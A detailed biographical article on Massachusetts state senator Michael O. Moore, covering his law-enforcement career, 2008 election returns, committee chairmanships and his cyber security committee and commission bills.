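# Michael O. Moore, Massachusetts state senator: career and legislative roles

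## From environmental police officer to state senator, 1982–2008

Michael O. Moore is a Democratic politician from Millbury, a town next to Worcester in central Massachusetts. He has represented the Second Worcester district in the state Senate since January 2009, and since 2023 he has chaired the legislature's joint committee on information technology, the internet and cybersecurity. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senator Michael O. Moore*, his district now includes Auburn, Grafton, Millbury, Shrewsbury, Westborough and the southeastern parts of Worcester. Before joining the Senate, he spent more than twenty years as an environmental police officer and then about four in the county sheriff's office. He also held elected office in Millbury from 2001.

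### How the legislature's committees work

The Massachusetts legislature, formally the General Court, has a 40-member Senate and a 160-member House. Each numbered General Court lasts two years (the 186th, Moore's first, covered 2009 and 2010), and members get new committee assignments at the start of each one. The Senate President, who leads the chamber, names the majority party's committee chairs and members, and the party's senators then ratify the list in a caucus. New assignments can raise or lower a senator's standing. In 2021, CommonWealth Beacon reported, Diana DiZoglio, who had often challenged the leadership over transparency, went from chairing the community development committee to a less visible post on export development.

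Most bills go to a joint committee, which has members and a chair from each chamber. The committee hears testimony and recommends what should happen to each bill. A favorable report recommends that the bill pass, but it still needs votes in both chambers. A chair's power is mostly in deciding which bills move, and when, before the committee reports on them. That choice matters a great deal because members had already filed about 3,000 bills when the 2021 assignments came out.

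Representatives outnumber senators on every joint committee, which gives the House and its chair an advantage over the Senate chair. A Senate chair generally needs House cooperation to get a bill out of committee.

### Twenty-two years in the environmental police

Moore graduated from the Waltham Police Academy in 1982, when he was about 19, and joined the Massachusetts Environmental Police the same year. Its officers enforce hunting, fishing and boating laws, patrol state parks and forests, and investigate illegal dumping and pollution. According to *Moore's Roots Shaped Him as a Lawmaker*, a profile in *The Grafton News* (Romaniec, 2016), Moore investigated reports of harm from medical waste and other hazardous materials, and saw how hard it was to hold companies to account even when he believed they were hurting people. Still, he remembered the work as "one of the best jobs going."

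At some point he moved to investigative work in the state Attorney General's office. An older, longer edition of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senator Michael O. Moore* says he "eventually" became an investigator there. *Meet Mike*, on his own website, says he was "eventually assigned," which suggests a posting from within the environmental police. A posting fits the lists of his jobs better, since they show him in the environmental police without a break from 1982 until he left for the sheriff's office. None of these sources dates the assignment.

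Moore earned his degrees while working. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles politicians' records, lists an associate degree in criminal justice from Quinsigamond Community College in 1988, a bachelor's in law enforcement from Western New England University in 1995, and a master's in criminal justice administration from the same university in 1996. The Legislature gives the same years. Romaniec writes that Moore joined the environmental police after his master's degree and stayed for 22 years, but that cannot be right, because he would then have been an officer until 2018, nine years into his time in the Senate.

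Accounts of Moore's life often give him 22 years in the environmental police. The Legislature dates that service from 1982 to 2005, while Vote Smart ends it in 2004. Both ranges can fit the 22-year figure, because an officer who started late in 1982 and left early in 2005 would have served 22 full years. Including his years at the sheriff's office, Moore spent about 26 years in law enforcement, and he later drew on that experience as chair of the legislature's public safety committee.

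### Town hall and the sheriff's office

Millbury voters elected Moore to the Board of Selectmen, the town's executive board, in 2001. He won reelection in 2004 and 2007, "overwhelmingly" according to the older official biography. He was still an environmental police officer during his first few years on the board.

That biography presents the 2004 opening of the Shoppes at Blackstone Valley as the main event of his time on the board. It describes the shopping center as the largest economic development project in Millbury's history and says it contributes about $1 million a year to the town's "commercial tax base." The figure probably refers to yearly tax receipts, since a tax base is the value of the property that a town can tax, and a large shopping center would presumably add far more than $1 million to that. The biography says the center opened "during his tenure" but doesn't say what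 part Moore played in the project.

In 2005 Moore moved to the Worcester County Sheriff's Office as assistant deputy superintendent. A Massachusetts sheriff runs the county jail and the house of correction, where people serve shorter sentences, so this was corrections work more than policing. The sheriff was Guy Glodis, a Democrat who had held the Second Worcester Senate seat that Moore would soon win. According to PD43+, the state's online archive of election results, Glodis won the seat in 1998, 2000 and 2002. He gave it up to run for sheriff in 2004 and won with 64% of the vote, as PD43+'s *Guy William Glodis* records. In The Reminder's *Worcester County Sheriff Guy Glodis announces bid for State Auditor's seat* (2010), he said he could have taken "the easy road" and run unopposed for a fourth Senate term.

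At the sheriff's office Moore oversaw three areas: community service by inmates, the reintegration of inmates after release, and safety programs for older residents. The official biography has most of the detail on what these involved:

- The Worcester County TRIAD program worked town by town to find out what threatened older people's safety. Its projects included house numbering and a bank of cell phones for calling 911.
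- The Area Law Enforcement Response Transmission program, or ALERT, sent police a daily email about inmates whom the county had recently released.
- The Responsible Fatherhood Initiative, which the state Department of Revenue sponsored, confirmed which inmates were parents, with the aim of reducing welfare fraud.

According to the biography, Moore developed ALERT and the fatherhood program, and the office created TRIAD under his leadership. Its boldest claim is that the Community Service Program under Moore "saved Worcester County cities and towns over $3.8 million in labor costs." The biography doesn't explain how this figure was calculated or how many years it covers. The savings depend on the hourly wage assigned to inmates' work and on whether the towns would otherwise have paid anyone to do it. If the total covers Moore's whole time in the job, it comes to a little under $1 million a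 year for the entire county. That is plausible enough, but the claim comes from his own office.

Sources differ on when Moore left the Board of Selectmen and the sheriff's office. The Legislature lists 2009 for both, while Vote Smart lists 2008. He won his Senate seat in November 2008 and took it in January 2009, so the two dates may be only a few weeks apart. His board elections were three years apart, so he left before his third term would have ended in 2010.

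### The 2008 election

The seat opened because Edward M. Augustus Jr., a Democrat who had succeeded Glodis, announced on February 8, 2008 that he would not run for a third term. His press release, posted on a Massachusetts political blog as Blue Mass Group's *AUGUSTUS WILL NOT SEEK 3RD TERM* (2008), gives the reason as "other professional interests," though he added that he had no immediate plans. He recalled telling voters at the start that he "didn't expect to serve forever." He timed the announcement for the weekend of the local party caucuses, when nomination papers would become available, so that possible successors could consider running. Other senators were leaving too. In its journal for December 4, the Massachusetts Senate (2008) recorded a farewell to four members who had decided not to run again.

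The district was somewhat different then, covering Auburn, Grafton, Leicester, Millbury, Shrewsbury, Upton and several Worcester neighborhoods, including Grafton Hill and Quinsigamond Village. Democrats had held it for only a decade. Matthew Amorello, a Republican, won it unopposed in 1994 and 1996, and Glodis captured it with 55% of the vote in 1998.

Moore had one opponent in the Democratic primary on September 16, whom Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts State Senate elections, 2008* identifies as Douglas A. Belanger. Moore won by 923 votes, 7,648 to 6,725 (53% to 47%). The table shows the town-by-town primary count from PD43+'s *2008 State Senate Democratic Primary* alongside the November figures from PD43+'s *2008 State Senate General Election*.

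| City or town | Primary: Moore | Primary: Belanger | November: Moore | November: Lebeaux | November: Baer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auburn | 1,062 | 727 | 5,191 | 2,938 | 272 |
| Grafton | 723 | 328 | 4,812 | 3,230 | 375 |
| Leicester | 437 | 1,369 | 3,303 | 1,596 | 233 |
| Millbury | 1,534 | 280 | 4,769 | 1,461 | 167 |
| Shrewsbury | 1,312 | 1,119 | 6,047 | 9,715 | 873 |
| Upton | 216 | 131 | 1,978 | 1,497 | 237 |
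| Worcester (part) | 2,364 | 2,771 | 15,134 | 4,220 | 1,179 |
| Total | 7,648 | 6,725 | 41,234 | 24,657 | 3,336 |

Moore owed his primary win to his home town, Millbury, which he carried by 1,254 votes. Belanger led by 331 votes in the rest of the district. He won Leicester by more than three to one and carried the Worcester neighborhoods, the largest block of votes. Political scientists call this pattern "friends and neighbors" voting, in which candidates run far ahead in the places where people know them. It is common in primaries, where voters cannot use party labels to choose.

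Neither the returns nor Moore's biographies describe the issues on which he and Belanger disagreed, and the nearest evidence comes from years later. When Belanger ran for a Worcester and Leicester seat in the state House in 2014, his platform, which Ballotpedia's *Douglas Belanger* reproduces, focused on budgets, aid to towns and public safety, and on asking of every new law, "Where is the money coming from?" Moore described himself to Romaniec in 2016 as a fiscally conservative Democrat who often voted with Republicans on transparency. If the two men already held these views in 2008, they may have differed little on spending, which would have left more room for local loyalty to decide the race. But this is a guess from later campaigns, and voters in 2008 may have seen sharper differences.

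Moore faced two opponents in November, both listed as being from Shrewsbury in the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2008 State Election Candidates*. John Lebeaux, the Republican, had a background in town government much like Moore's. The Community Advocate, a local newspaper, later described him as a five-term Shrewsbury selectman who had managed his family's nursery business for 26 years, until 2009. Steven Baer ran for the Green-Rainbow Party, the state's Green party. Both men were unopposed in their primaries, where Lebeaux received 1,497 votes (PD43+, *2008 State Senate Republican Primary*) and Baer received eight (PD43+, *2008 State Senate Green-Rainbow Primary*). Voters cast 14,886 ballots in the Democratic primary.

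Moore won the general election by 16,577 votes, carrying every community except Shrewsbury, where Lebeaux won by more than 3,600. Belanger had won Worcester in the September primary, but the city supplied about two-thirds of Moore's margin in the general election. Moore also won Leicester, Belanger's other base, by two to one, so the primary seems to have done Moore little lasting damage among the party's voters.

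His official biography puts his share of the vote at 60%, while the state's summary has 59%. Both figures can come from the same count, depending on which ballots go into the total:

- The state leaves out the 5,511 blank ballots but includes 121 votes for "all others." Moore's 41,234 votes are then 59.46% of 69,348, which rounds down to 59%.
- With only the three named candidates in the total, his share is 59.56% of 69,227, which rounds up to 60%.

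The biography's figure may come from the second sum, or from rounding a number in the high fifties to the nearest ten. The discrepancy is trivial either way.

Augustus's press release put his 2006 vote share at 63%, but the state's figure, in PD43+'s *Edward M Augustus Jr*, is 67.5%. The lower figure matches his 33,187 votes as a share of all 52,545 ballots, including blanks. Measured the same way, Moore won 55% in 2008.

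## Elections and committee chairmanships, 2009–2022

Moore had no close race from 2010 through 2020. According to PD43+, he ran unopposed in the 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2020 general elections. He won 68% of the vote against Republican Stephen Simonian in 2012 and 74% against Republican Mesfin Beshir in 2016. No Democrat challenged him in a primary in those years. James Knowlton ran as a write-in candidate in the 2010 Republican primary but did not reach the November ballot.

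Moore's seat was safe, and his career changed mainly in his committee posts. He led at least one committee in every session from 2009 to 2022, and Senate Presidents Therese Murray, Stanley Rosenberg and Karen Spilka each gave him chairmanships.

### Committee posts by session

| Session | Chair | Vice chair | Other standing committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Community Development and Small Business | Elder Affairs | Post Audit and Oversight; Bonding; Environment |
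| 2011–2012 | Higher Education | Public Safety and Homeland Security | Ways and Means; Post Audit and Oversight |
| 2013–2014 | Higher Education | Public Safety and Homeland Security | Ways and Means; Post Audit and Oversight; Bonding; Labor; Transportation |
| 2015–2016 | Higher Education | Public Safety and Homeland Security | Ways and Means; Post Audit and Oversight; Bonding; Labor; Intergovernmental Affairs |
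| 2017–2018 | Higher Education; Municipalities and Regional Government; Public Safety and Homeland Security (from mid-2017) | Public Safety and Homeland Security (until mid-2017) | Ways and Means; Post Audit and Oversight; Bonding; State Administration |
| 2019–2020 | Public Safety and Homeland Security; Bonding | Financial Services | Ways and Means; Post Audit and Oversight; Labor |
| 2021–2022 | Post Audit and Oversight | Financial Services | Ways and Means; Public Safety and Homeland Security; Environment; Intergovernmental Affairs |

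Moore became chair of Higher Education and vice chair of Public Safety at the same time. Both posts first appear in the January 20 entry of the Massachusetts Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2011). The journal lists each committee's members without titles, but the chair comes first and the vice chair second. Eleven days later, the blogger kgilnack (2011) posted a list with titles, *2011-2012 Massachusetts HOUSE & SENATE Leadership & Committee Assignments*, and the titles match the journal's order.

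The Massachusetts Senate's *Journal of the Senate* lists Moore in the same two positions in its 2013 and 2015 editions. The Massachusetts Legislature's official list with titles for 2015–2016 adds a seat on a special Senate committee on opioid addiction. Readers checking the earlier journals could confuse him with Richard T. Moore of Uxbridge, another Democratic senator, who chaired Health Care Financing in 2009 and 2011.

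Moore's official biographies are less reliable for dates. The older one, from the Massachusetts Legislature, lists him as "currently" chair of Higher Education. Its other committees match the January 2013 journal exactly, including a Transportation seat he no longer had in 2015, so the text must date from 2013 or 2014. The Legislature still had it on its page for the 2019–2020 session, by which time he chaired Public Safety.

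### Small business and the first term

Murray gave Moore his first chairmanship in February 2009, about a month after he took his seat. The appointment was only a modest distinction, because the Massachusetts Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2009) lists 32 committees and there were only 35 Democrats to lead them.

Moore spent two years on the Joint Committee on Community Development and Small Business, which handled bills to protect small and family-owned companies, according to the older biography. The biography doesn't single out any bill from that period. He was also vice chair of Elder Affairs, a subject he knew from running safety programs for older people at the sheriff's office, and sat on the environment committee. He had no seat on Public Safety in that first term, despite his 22 years in law enforcement.

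According to the same biography, Moore turned down the pay raise legislators were due in early 2009 because he hadn't started the work yet and the state was badly short of money.

### Votes on the Senate's rules

At the start of each session, the Senate debates its own rules and its joint rules with the House. Republicans, who never held more than six seats in the sessions described here, used these debates to push for more open procedures. Moore has said he often sides with them on transparency, and the recorded votes allow a limited check of that claim.

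In his first two sessions he voted with his party's leaders. In 2009 he opposed a Republican proposal to have the two chambers announce, by March 15 each year, the minimum aid that cities and towns would receive. It lost 30 to 3. In 2011 he voted against posting committees' roll-call votes on the legislature's website, although four Democrats joined the four Republicans in favor. That proposal lost 31 to 8. Two years later he voted for a similar rule, which passed 35 to 0 after senators added a requirement that committee chairs supply a statement of context with the votes.

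In January 2015, Moore cast the vote that best fits his description of himself. He was the only Democrat to support a Republican amendment requiring the Ways and Means Committee, when presenting its budget, to identify any reliance on one-time revenue or off-budget spending. The amendment would also have kept any tax increase off the Senate floor until the bill had been online for seven days. It lost 31 to 7. Moore was a member of Ways and Means at the time.

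On the same day, though, he voted against two other proposals that every Republican supported. One would have barred the Senate from meeting past midnight without unanimous consent, and the other would have guaranteed committee members four hours to review a committee poll before voting in it. Together, these few procedural votes show that he was willing to cross party lines alone, but not how often he did so overall.

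### Higher Education, from 2011

Moore's longest chairmanship was of the Higher Education committee, which he led from January 2011 until at least mid-2017. He was not on the committee in 2009. The committee reviews bills on the state's public and private colleges, including bills on tuition, student loans and campus sexual violence, according to the Office of Senator Michael O. Moore's *Moore Tapped for Two Legislative Committee Chairmanships*.

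His 2011 appointments also put him on Ways and Means, which has jurisdiction over the Senate budget, according to the Worcester Business Journal's *New committee posts for Moore*. The two posts complemented each other because public colleges depend on state money. The older biography lists "Community College Reform included in the Fiscal Year 2013 Budget" among his career highlights. He could have influenced that reform from either committee, but the biography doesn't include what the reform changed or which parts were his work.

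The chairmanship led to other roles. By 2013 or 2014 he was on the legislative advisory committee of the New England Board of Higher Education and the advisory board of Worcester State University's nursing department.

Rosenberg kept Moore as Higher Education chair after becoming Senate President in 2015, and the law firm Mintz listed him in that role in its account of that January's appointments. Several of the state's top higher education jobs changed hands that year, and Moore helped organize an informal meeting between the committee and the new leaders. According to Upton Daily's *Sen. Moore Convenes Meeting with Higher Education Leaders* (2015), the aim was to let the two sides talk openly and begin working together. Marty Meehan, the new president of the University of Massachusetts, and Carlos Santiago, the state's higher education commissioner, attended.

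In December 2016 Moore joined Rosenberg and the president of Québec's National Assembly, Jacques Chagnon, at the State House to announce the members of a joint research council, according to Moore's *Sen. Moore Attends MA-Québec Research Council Announcement* (2016). Both events were about building relationships and show little about how he handled the bills before his committee.

### Three joint committees in 2017

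In early 2017 Rosenberg reappointed Moore to Higher Education and also made him chair of Municipalities and Regional Government. That committee covers zoning, regional planning, county matters and home rule petitions, in which a city or town requests a state law that applies only there. Moore said he looked forward to "applying my knowledge as a former selectman."

Moore was still vice chair of Public Safety under James Timilty of Walpole, who had been its Senate chair since at least 2009. When Timilty left the Senate, Moore became acting chair. *Senator Appointed Acting Chair of Legislative Committee*, from Moore's office, reports that the committee had 261 bills before it, including proposals to restrict drones and standardize searches for missing persons, and that Moore had already presided over two hearings. The House chair, Harold Naughton of Clinton, said he had known Moore since his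 days in the Environmental Police and considered him a friend.

Senate President Rosenberg made the appointment permanent on July 26, 2017. *Sen. Moore Appointed to Serve as Senate Chair of the Joint Committee* (Moore, 2017) quoted Rosenberg on Moore's "professional knowledge and experience in public safety." Moore had been vice chair for six and a half years, and the opening came from a resignation in the middle of a session, when a vice chair is the obvious replacement. His police background may well have helped, but his seniority on the committee would probably have been enough.

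For at least part of 2017, Moore led three joint committees and the temporary special committee on cyber security. By early 2019, he no longer led Higher Education or Municipalities.

### Public Safety and Bonding, 2019–2020

Harriette Chandler briefly succeeded Rosenberg as Senate President, and Spilka took over in July 2018. In early 2019 Spilka reappointed Moore to the Public Safety committee. *Senator takes helm of Public Safety, Senate Bonding Committees*, published by Moore's office, lists subjects the committee handles, including firearms, fire laws, prisons and jails, civil defense and the prevention of terrorist attacks. Moore had direct experience with several of these, having enforced hunting laws and overseen inmate programs.

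Spilka also made him chair of the Senate Committee on Bonding, Capital Expenditures and State Assets, as *2019-2020 Senate Committee Assignments* confirms. The committee considers bills on state land, buildings and bonds. Its role dates from February 2009, when the majority leader, Frederick Berry, proposed a rule for a standing committee to review every bill that pledged the state's credit. Murray named Moore to the committee the same day. He was off it in 2011–2012 but returned in 2013.

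His third post was vice chair of Financial Services, a joint committee that deals with banking, among other things.

### Laws on assault and abuse

Moore's biographies credit him with a part in three laws that protect people from assault or abuse, but they describe the laws more clearly than his role in them. The newer biography, from the Massachusetts Legislature, says he "stewarded" two of the three through the legislature, which could mean anything from writing a bill to persuading colleagues to vote for it.

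The oldest of the three laws strengthened protections for nurses and other health care providers against assault and battery on the job. Moore's role is fairly clear, since the older biography says he filed legislation on the subject. That biography also lists the law among his career highlights, so it probably passed by 2014. Neither biography gives the penalties.

Nicky's Law followed in 2020. It requires the Disabled Persons Protection Commission, the state agency that investigates abuse of adults with disabilities, to keep a registry of people it has found to have abused someone in their care. The registry is meant to stop them from taking another caretaking job. An ordinary criminal record check can miss these findings because they are not criminal convictions.

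The newer biography describes the law in one place as covering abuse or neglect of people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, and in another as covering abuse of people with disabilities in general.

Moore had been working on this or a similar issue for some years. In mid-2017 his website carried a post headed "Moore-Sponsored Disability Protection Bill Receives Public Hearing." The bill was probably an earlier version of the registry bill, though the headline alone is not enough to confirm this.

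The campus sexual assault law, which the biography dates to 2021, has the most detailed requirements. Colleges and universities must:

- hire confidential advisors who can explain to students how to report a sexual assault;
- complete and share an annual report on sexual violence on campus;
- sign agreements with local police and with rape crisis centers;
- follow statewide guidelines when they handle allegations of sexual misconduct.

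This law is the easiest to connect to one of his chairmanships. The Higher Education committee's work included campus sexual violence. Another post on his website, from mid-2017, when he still led that committee, is about a bill to strengthen protections at colleges. If that was the same proposal, it took more than three years to become law, and by then he had been out of the chairmanship for at least two years.

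Two other laws on his lists of highlights have less to do with the committees he led. One repealed the "fair share" requirement in the state's health care reform law, under which employers who contributed too little to their workers' health insurance had to pay the state. The other, closer to his first career, raised the penalties for poaching and directed Massachusetts to join the Interstate Wildlife Violator Compact as its 50th state. States in the compact share information on people who break hunting and fishing laws. The biography gives no date for the poaching law.

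### From Public Safety to Post Audit and Oversight, 2021

In February 2021 Spilka moved Moore from chairing Public Safety to chairing the Senate Committee on Post Audit and Oversight, which examines how state agencies carry out the law and spend public money. Walter Timilty of Milton took over Public Safety. He is a different senator from James Timilty, whom Moore had replaced there in 2017.

Moore, a former officer, lost the Public Safety chair soon after Massachusetts passed its 2020 policing law, which created a commission that can certify police officers and revoke their certification. The committee was about to oversee how the state put the law into effect. There is little evidence that Spilka reassigned Moore because of his background as an officer and the new law. CommonWealth Beacon's report on the appointments gives no reason for the move, and Moore's vote on the law, whichever way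 he voted, would not by itself show why she reassigned him.

The timing also has ordinary explanations. Every chairmanship is open at the start of a session. The committee's House chair also changed, because Naughton had retired. His successor, Carlos Gonzalez of Springfield, had helped negotiate the final policing law.

It is also unclear whether this was a demotion. Moore went from two chairmanships to one, but CommonWealth Beacon's report does not include him in its passage on legislators whose roles may have shrunk. The separate Senate committee on bonding, which he had also chaired, was no longer on the list of Senate committees by then. The Massachusetts Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2021) lists bonding as a joint committee under another senator. Moore kept his seat on Ways and Means, remained vice chair of Financial Services, and stayed on Public Safety as an ordinary member.

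Moore had already served on his new committee, Post Audit and Oversight, in all six of his previous sessions, longer than on any other committee. The same February list does not include him among the first senators on the new technology committee, under Barry Finegold of Andover.

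## The cyber security inquiry and its results, 2017–2022

Moore came to cyber security through his work on public safety. In November 2014 the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) made him vice chair of its committee on law, justice and public safety, according to Upton Daily's *Moore Named Vice-Chair of NCSL Law, Justice and Public Safety Committee* (2014). He later represented NCSL on two federal advisory committees, joining one about a year before the Senate's cyber security inquiry and the other after it ended.

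### Federal advisory posts

The Global Advisory Committee advises the US Attorney General on information sharing, mainly on how American police forces, courts and prisons exchange records electronically. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Global Justice Information Sharing Initiative (Global)* calls it a "group of groups," with more than 30 member organizations. Each organization picks one representative for a renewable two-year term, according to the bureau's *Global Advisory Committee (GAC) Membership*.

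Moore was appointed in about June 2016. Fellow legislators from around the country chose him for the unpaid post, according to Senator Mike Moore's *Sen. Moore Appointed to Advisory Committee to the U.S. Attorney General*. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Global Justice Information Sharing Initiative Organizational Structure* (2019) still lists him as a member in May 2019. The undated membership page also lists him and must be later, because the chair it names, Michael Milstead, was vice chair in 2019. It is unclear whether or when Moore left.

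FirstNet is a nationwide wireless broadband network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers. A 2012 federal law set up an authority within the Commerce Department to get the network built, and the authority chose AT&T as its private partner in 2017. The authority's Public Safety Advisory Committee has more than 40 members, who tell it what emergency workers need from features such as push-to-talk calling, location tracking and telehealth.

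Brian Feldman held the state legislatures' seat on that committee in September 2018 (FirstNet Authority, 2018). Moore had the seat by June 2020 (FirstNet Authority, 2020) and still held it in August 2022 (FirstNet Authority, 2022). He therefore joined too late for FirstNet to have prompted his interest in the subject.

### Senate Order 2060

On May 3, 2017, the Senate adopted Order 2060, which created the Special Senate Committee on Cyber Security Readiness. Rosenberg made Moore its chair the same day. In *Moore Tapped to Lead Senate Cyber Security Initiative* (Moore, 2017), Moore said the state needed to protect sensitive information because it was delivering more services online. The announcement also mentioned his Justice Department post and law enforcement career.

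The idea for the study may have come from Senate President Rosenberg rather than Moore. The Massachusetts Legislature's *establishing a Special Senate Committee on cyber security readiness* (2017) lists Moore as the order's sponsor. But Government Technology's *Massachusetts Lawmakers Push to Establish a Cyber Commission*, which draws on a 2021 interview with Moore, traces the study to a request from Rosenberg. Both accounts can be true, since a Senate President can ask a senator to file an order for a study.

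The Senate President picked four of the committee's five members and the minority leader picked the fifth. Cynthia Creem was vice chair, and the others were Michael Brady, Eric Lesser and one Republican, Ryan Fattman.

Other officials were working on the same problem. Mintz's *Massachusetts Lawmakers Turn Attention to Cybersecurity* (2017) describes four related bills then before the legislature, two of which would have set up their own study groups. On August 1 Governor Charlie Baker's administration announced a new cabinet-level department, the Executive Office of Technology Services and Security, to centralize the state's computer systems.

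### Four meetings and three witnesses

The Special Senate Committee on Cyber Security Readiness met four times between June and November 2017. On June 6 the members discussed their purpose and possible visits to sites including the state's technology office, the National White Collar Crime Center and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which ran a simulated attack called "Game of Threats." The committee's report summarizes each meeting but doesn't describe any visits.

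The first two witnesses appeared on October 3. Christopher Kelly ran the Attorney General's digital evidence laboratory, which examines phones and computers for criminal investigations. His biggest problem was money. An outside vendor charged up to $2,000 to unlock a single device, and a specialized course for his eight employees would have cost $32,000, more than the lab's annual budget (presumably for training). Kelly also told the senators that nobody checked whether companies encrypted personal data as the law required. The state could penalize a company only after a breach.

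Dennis McDermitt, the new technology department's security chief, was most worried about critical infrastructure such as power and water. He warned that a utility could comply with every reporting rule and still be unready for an attack. He recommended that the state regularly hire or assign people to try to break into its own networks (red teaming). According to notes in the report's appendix, he had "not been able to engage" the Secretary of State's office on election security. The main text mentions only that elections were the Secretary's responsibility.

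On October 17 the senators heard from Brandon Brin, the legislature's information technology director. He made the widest range of proposals, including cyber security lessons in schools, training for state and town employees, clearer rules on reporting data breaches, and legal protection for researchers who report security flaws. He also wanted a single body to coordinate state and local agencies.

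The November 8 meeting had no witnesses. The senators discussed whether to give authority over cyber security to a new agency, an existing one or several at once. They were still drawing up basic questions for future speakers, such as which agencies already dealt with the subject. The report describes no later meetings, although its references list in-person conversations with Matt Campbell and Glen Lyford the following week.

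All three witnesses worked for the state. No utility, bank, hospital or technology company testified, and neither did the Department of Public Utilities, whose oversight the committee later criticized. Government Technology mentions input from finance and health care, but that input may have come later, when Moore was drafting legislation. The committee therefore had a better basis for its findings about state government than for those about private companies.

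The order set a deadline of March 30, 2018. On March 29, the Senate reopened it, adopted an amendment from Moore and passed the order again, presumably to allow more time. The report cites web pages from mid-April, so the committee was still working on it after March 30. The Senate placed the report on file on August 16, 2018, the only action listed in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Report of the Special Senate Committee on Cyber Security Readiness* (2018).

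### What the committee found

The committee concluded that Massachusetts was "in an extremely vulnerable position." It pointed to recent breaches in Holyoke, Leominster and Brookline but gave no details. Most of its examples came from outside the state, such as the March 2018 attack on Atlanta, in which hackers locked the city's files and demanded a ransom.

The report's main finding was that the state had plans but no way to enforce them. The state's cybercrime plan dated from 2007 and dealt mostly with helping police investigate crimes after they had happened. The committee acknowledged that the plan was not designed to cover prevention or to serve as a statewide blueprint. Homeland security officials added preventive measures in 2014, and technology officials set priorities in 2016, but neither group could enforce them. The report credits the 2016 priorities to a technology department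 that did not exist until 2017, so they probably came from its predecessor, the Massachusetts Office of Information Technology.

The state also had no agreed definition of cybersecurity. People used the word for protecting personal data, for keeping power and water running, and for recruiting technical staff and teaching computer science. These tasks need different kinds of experts. Without a definition, it was hard to decide which agency should be responsible for what.

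Private companies had little outside oversight of their cyber security. Since 2010, state regulations had required them to have a security program for residents' personal information, but each company monitored its own compliance. Utilities likewise certified their own security to the Department of Public Utilities. Federal standards for the electric grid covered only transmission facilities above 100 kilovolts, while substations serving the Boston area typically ran at about 34 kilovolts.

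The committee concluded from this that a hacker could break into one station "with relative ease" and take over the utilities of an entire city or town. This was its most alarming claim, but it offered no test or past incident to support it. It also wrongly described the federal grid standards as neither required nor enforced, when they are mandatory for the facilities they cover. The exemption for smaller facilities was a real gap, but the report doesn't show how easily an attacker could have exploited it.

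### The two recommendations

The committee's first recommendation was a permanent joint committee on cybersecurity to review and propose legislation. In a memo to her colleagues on November 17, 2017, Creem had written that bills on cyber security and consumer privacy were scattered among more than half a dozen committees, and had suggested creating a new committee or expanding an existing one. She thought the special committee probably didn't have time to recommend specific laws.

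The second recommendation was a Cybersecurity Control and Review Board. It would have five members, with one expert each for business, finance, health and utilities, plus a general cybersecurity specialist. The board would report to the new technology department and advise the legislature on laws and spending. Its other proposed duties were to:

- study the state's existing protections and help companies assess their own;
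- write rules on data protection, employee training and public agencies' software purchases, along with a model response to data breaches and a curriculum for schools;
- enforce those rules in state offices and at companies with state accreditation;
- continuously test the systems of state agencies, towns and accredited companies;
- set mandatory self-audits for organizations that hold sensitive data or run critical infrastructure.

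This was a great deal of work for five people. The report calls the board "advisory" but gives it the power to make and enforce rules. It also includes no estimate of the board's staff or cost. Self-audits were a surprising choice for a committee that had just criticized utilities for certifying themselves.

Later in 2018, Moore joined a panel on cyber security policy at the Advanced Cyber Security Center's annual conference. He wrote in a post that the panel discussed the Senate's efforts on data privacy and uniform standards, and he mentioned the two recommendations as background.

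### Three bills for the board

Moore filed a bill based on the second recommendation in January 2019, with Senator Rebecca Rausch as co-petitioner. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.1887* turned the five-member board into a larger and weaker commission. It set the membership at 13 but listed 15 seats, four of them for legislators. The commission would base its standards on the federal government's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of guidelines. The bill left out the continuous testing and the school curriculum, and gave the commission no express power to enforce its standards.

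The bill would still have required any company that had a state contract, or that handled critical infrastructure or "critical data," to adopt the commission's standards for its industry. Its definition of critical data included names and addresses, so the requirement, read literally, could have applied to almost any business with a customer list.

The Joint Committee on State Administration and Regulatory Oversight held a hearing on the bill on October 1, 2019, and reported it favorably on May 28, 2020. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing a Cybersecurity Control and Review Commission* (2019), the bill then went to the two chambers' Rules committees and died when the session ended in January 2021. Moore blamed the pandemic, telling Government Technology that "a lot of legislative issues went on the back burner."

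He filed a new version, S.2088, on January 29, 2021. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing a Cybersecurity Control and Review Commission* (2021) removed the legislators from the commission and had the governor appoint 12 of its 15 members, but kept the requirement for businesses.

In his July 20 testimony for the bill, Moore cited malware that had stopped vehicle inspections across the state and ransomware that had halted ferry bookings for Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard (*Senator Moore delivers testimony in support of his bill*, Moore, 2021). He also described a hacker's attempt to raise the sodium hydroxide in a Florida town's water to a potentially fatal level. Marc Pacheco, the oversight committee's Senate chair, signed on to the bill two days later.

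Pacheco's committee reported the bill favorably on September 14, according to Senator Mike Moore's *Senator Moore's Cybersecurity Legislation is Favorably Reported out of Committee* (2021). The Massachusetts Legislature recorded the report two days later and sent the bill to Senate Ways and Means, where it stayed until the session ended in January 2023. Moore sat on Ways and Means, but ordinary members have little control over which bills move. Cost may have been an obstacle, since Representative Tami Gouveia, a cosponsor, had told Government Technology that finding the money "might be a challenge."

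The third version, S.36 (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act establishing a Cybersecurity Control and Review Commission*, 2023), was nearly identical to the second. It went to the technology committee, which Moore was about to chair. The committee folded it into the broader bill described in Senator Mike Moore's *Landmark Cybersecurity and AI Bill Approved by Legislative Committee* (2023). All three versions would have required the commission to send a confidential annual report to the special Senate committee, which had finished its work in 2018. Moore kept this provision in the 2023 version even though a permanent committee existed by then.

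### A technology committee without Moore

The legislature created that permanent committee in February 2021, two and a half years after the report. Spilka and the new House Speaker, Ronald Mariano, announced it together with joint committees on COVID-19 and racial equity. They said the three subjects needed "sustained attention and policy expertise," according to the Massachusetts Bankers Association's *Speaker Mariano Names House Leadership Team* (2021). The Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 68* (2021), the House's proposed joint rules for the session, also includes the committee.

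Finegold became Senate chair and Linda Dean Campbell of Methuen became House chair. The Massachusetts Senate journal for February 16 lists Susan Moran, Jason Lewis, Lesser and Mark Montigny as the other Democratic senators. Moore, by then chair of Post Audit and Oversight, was not a member.

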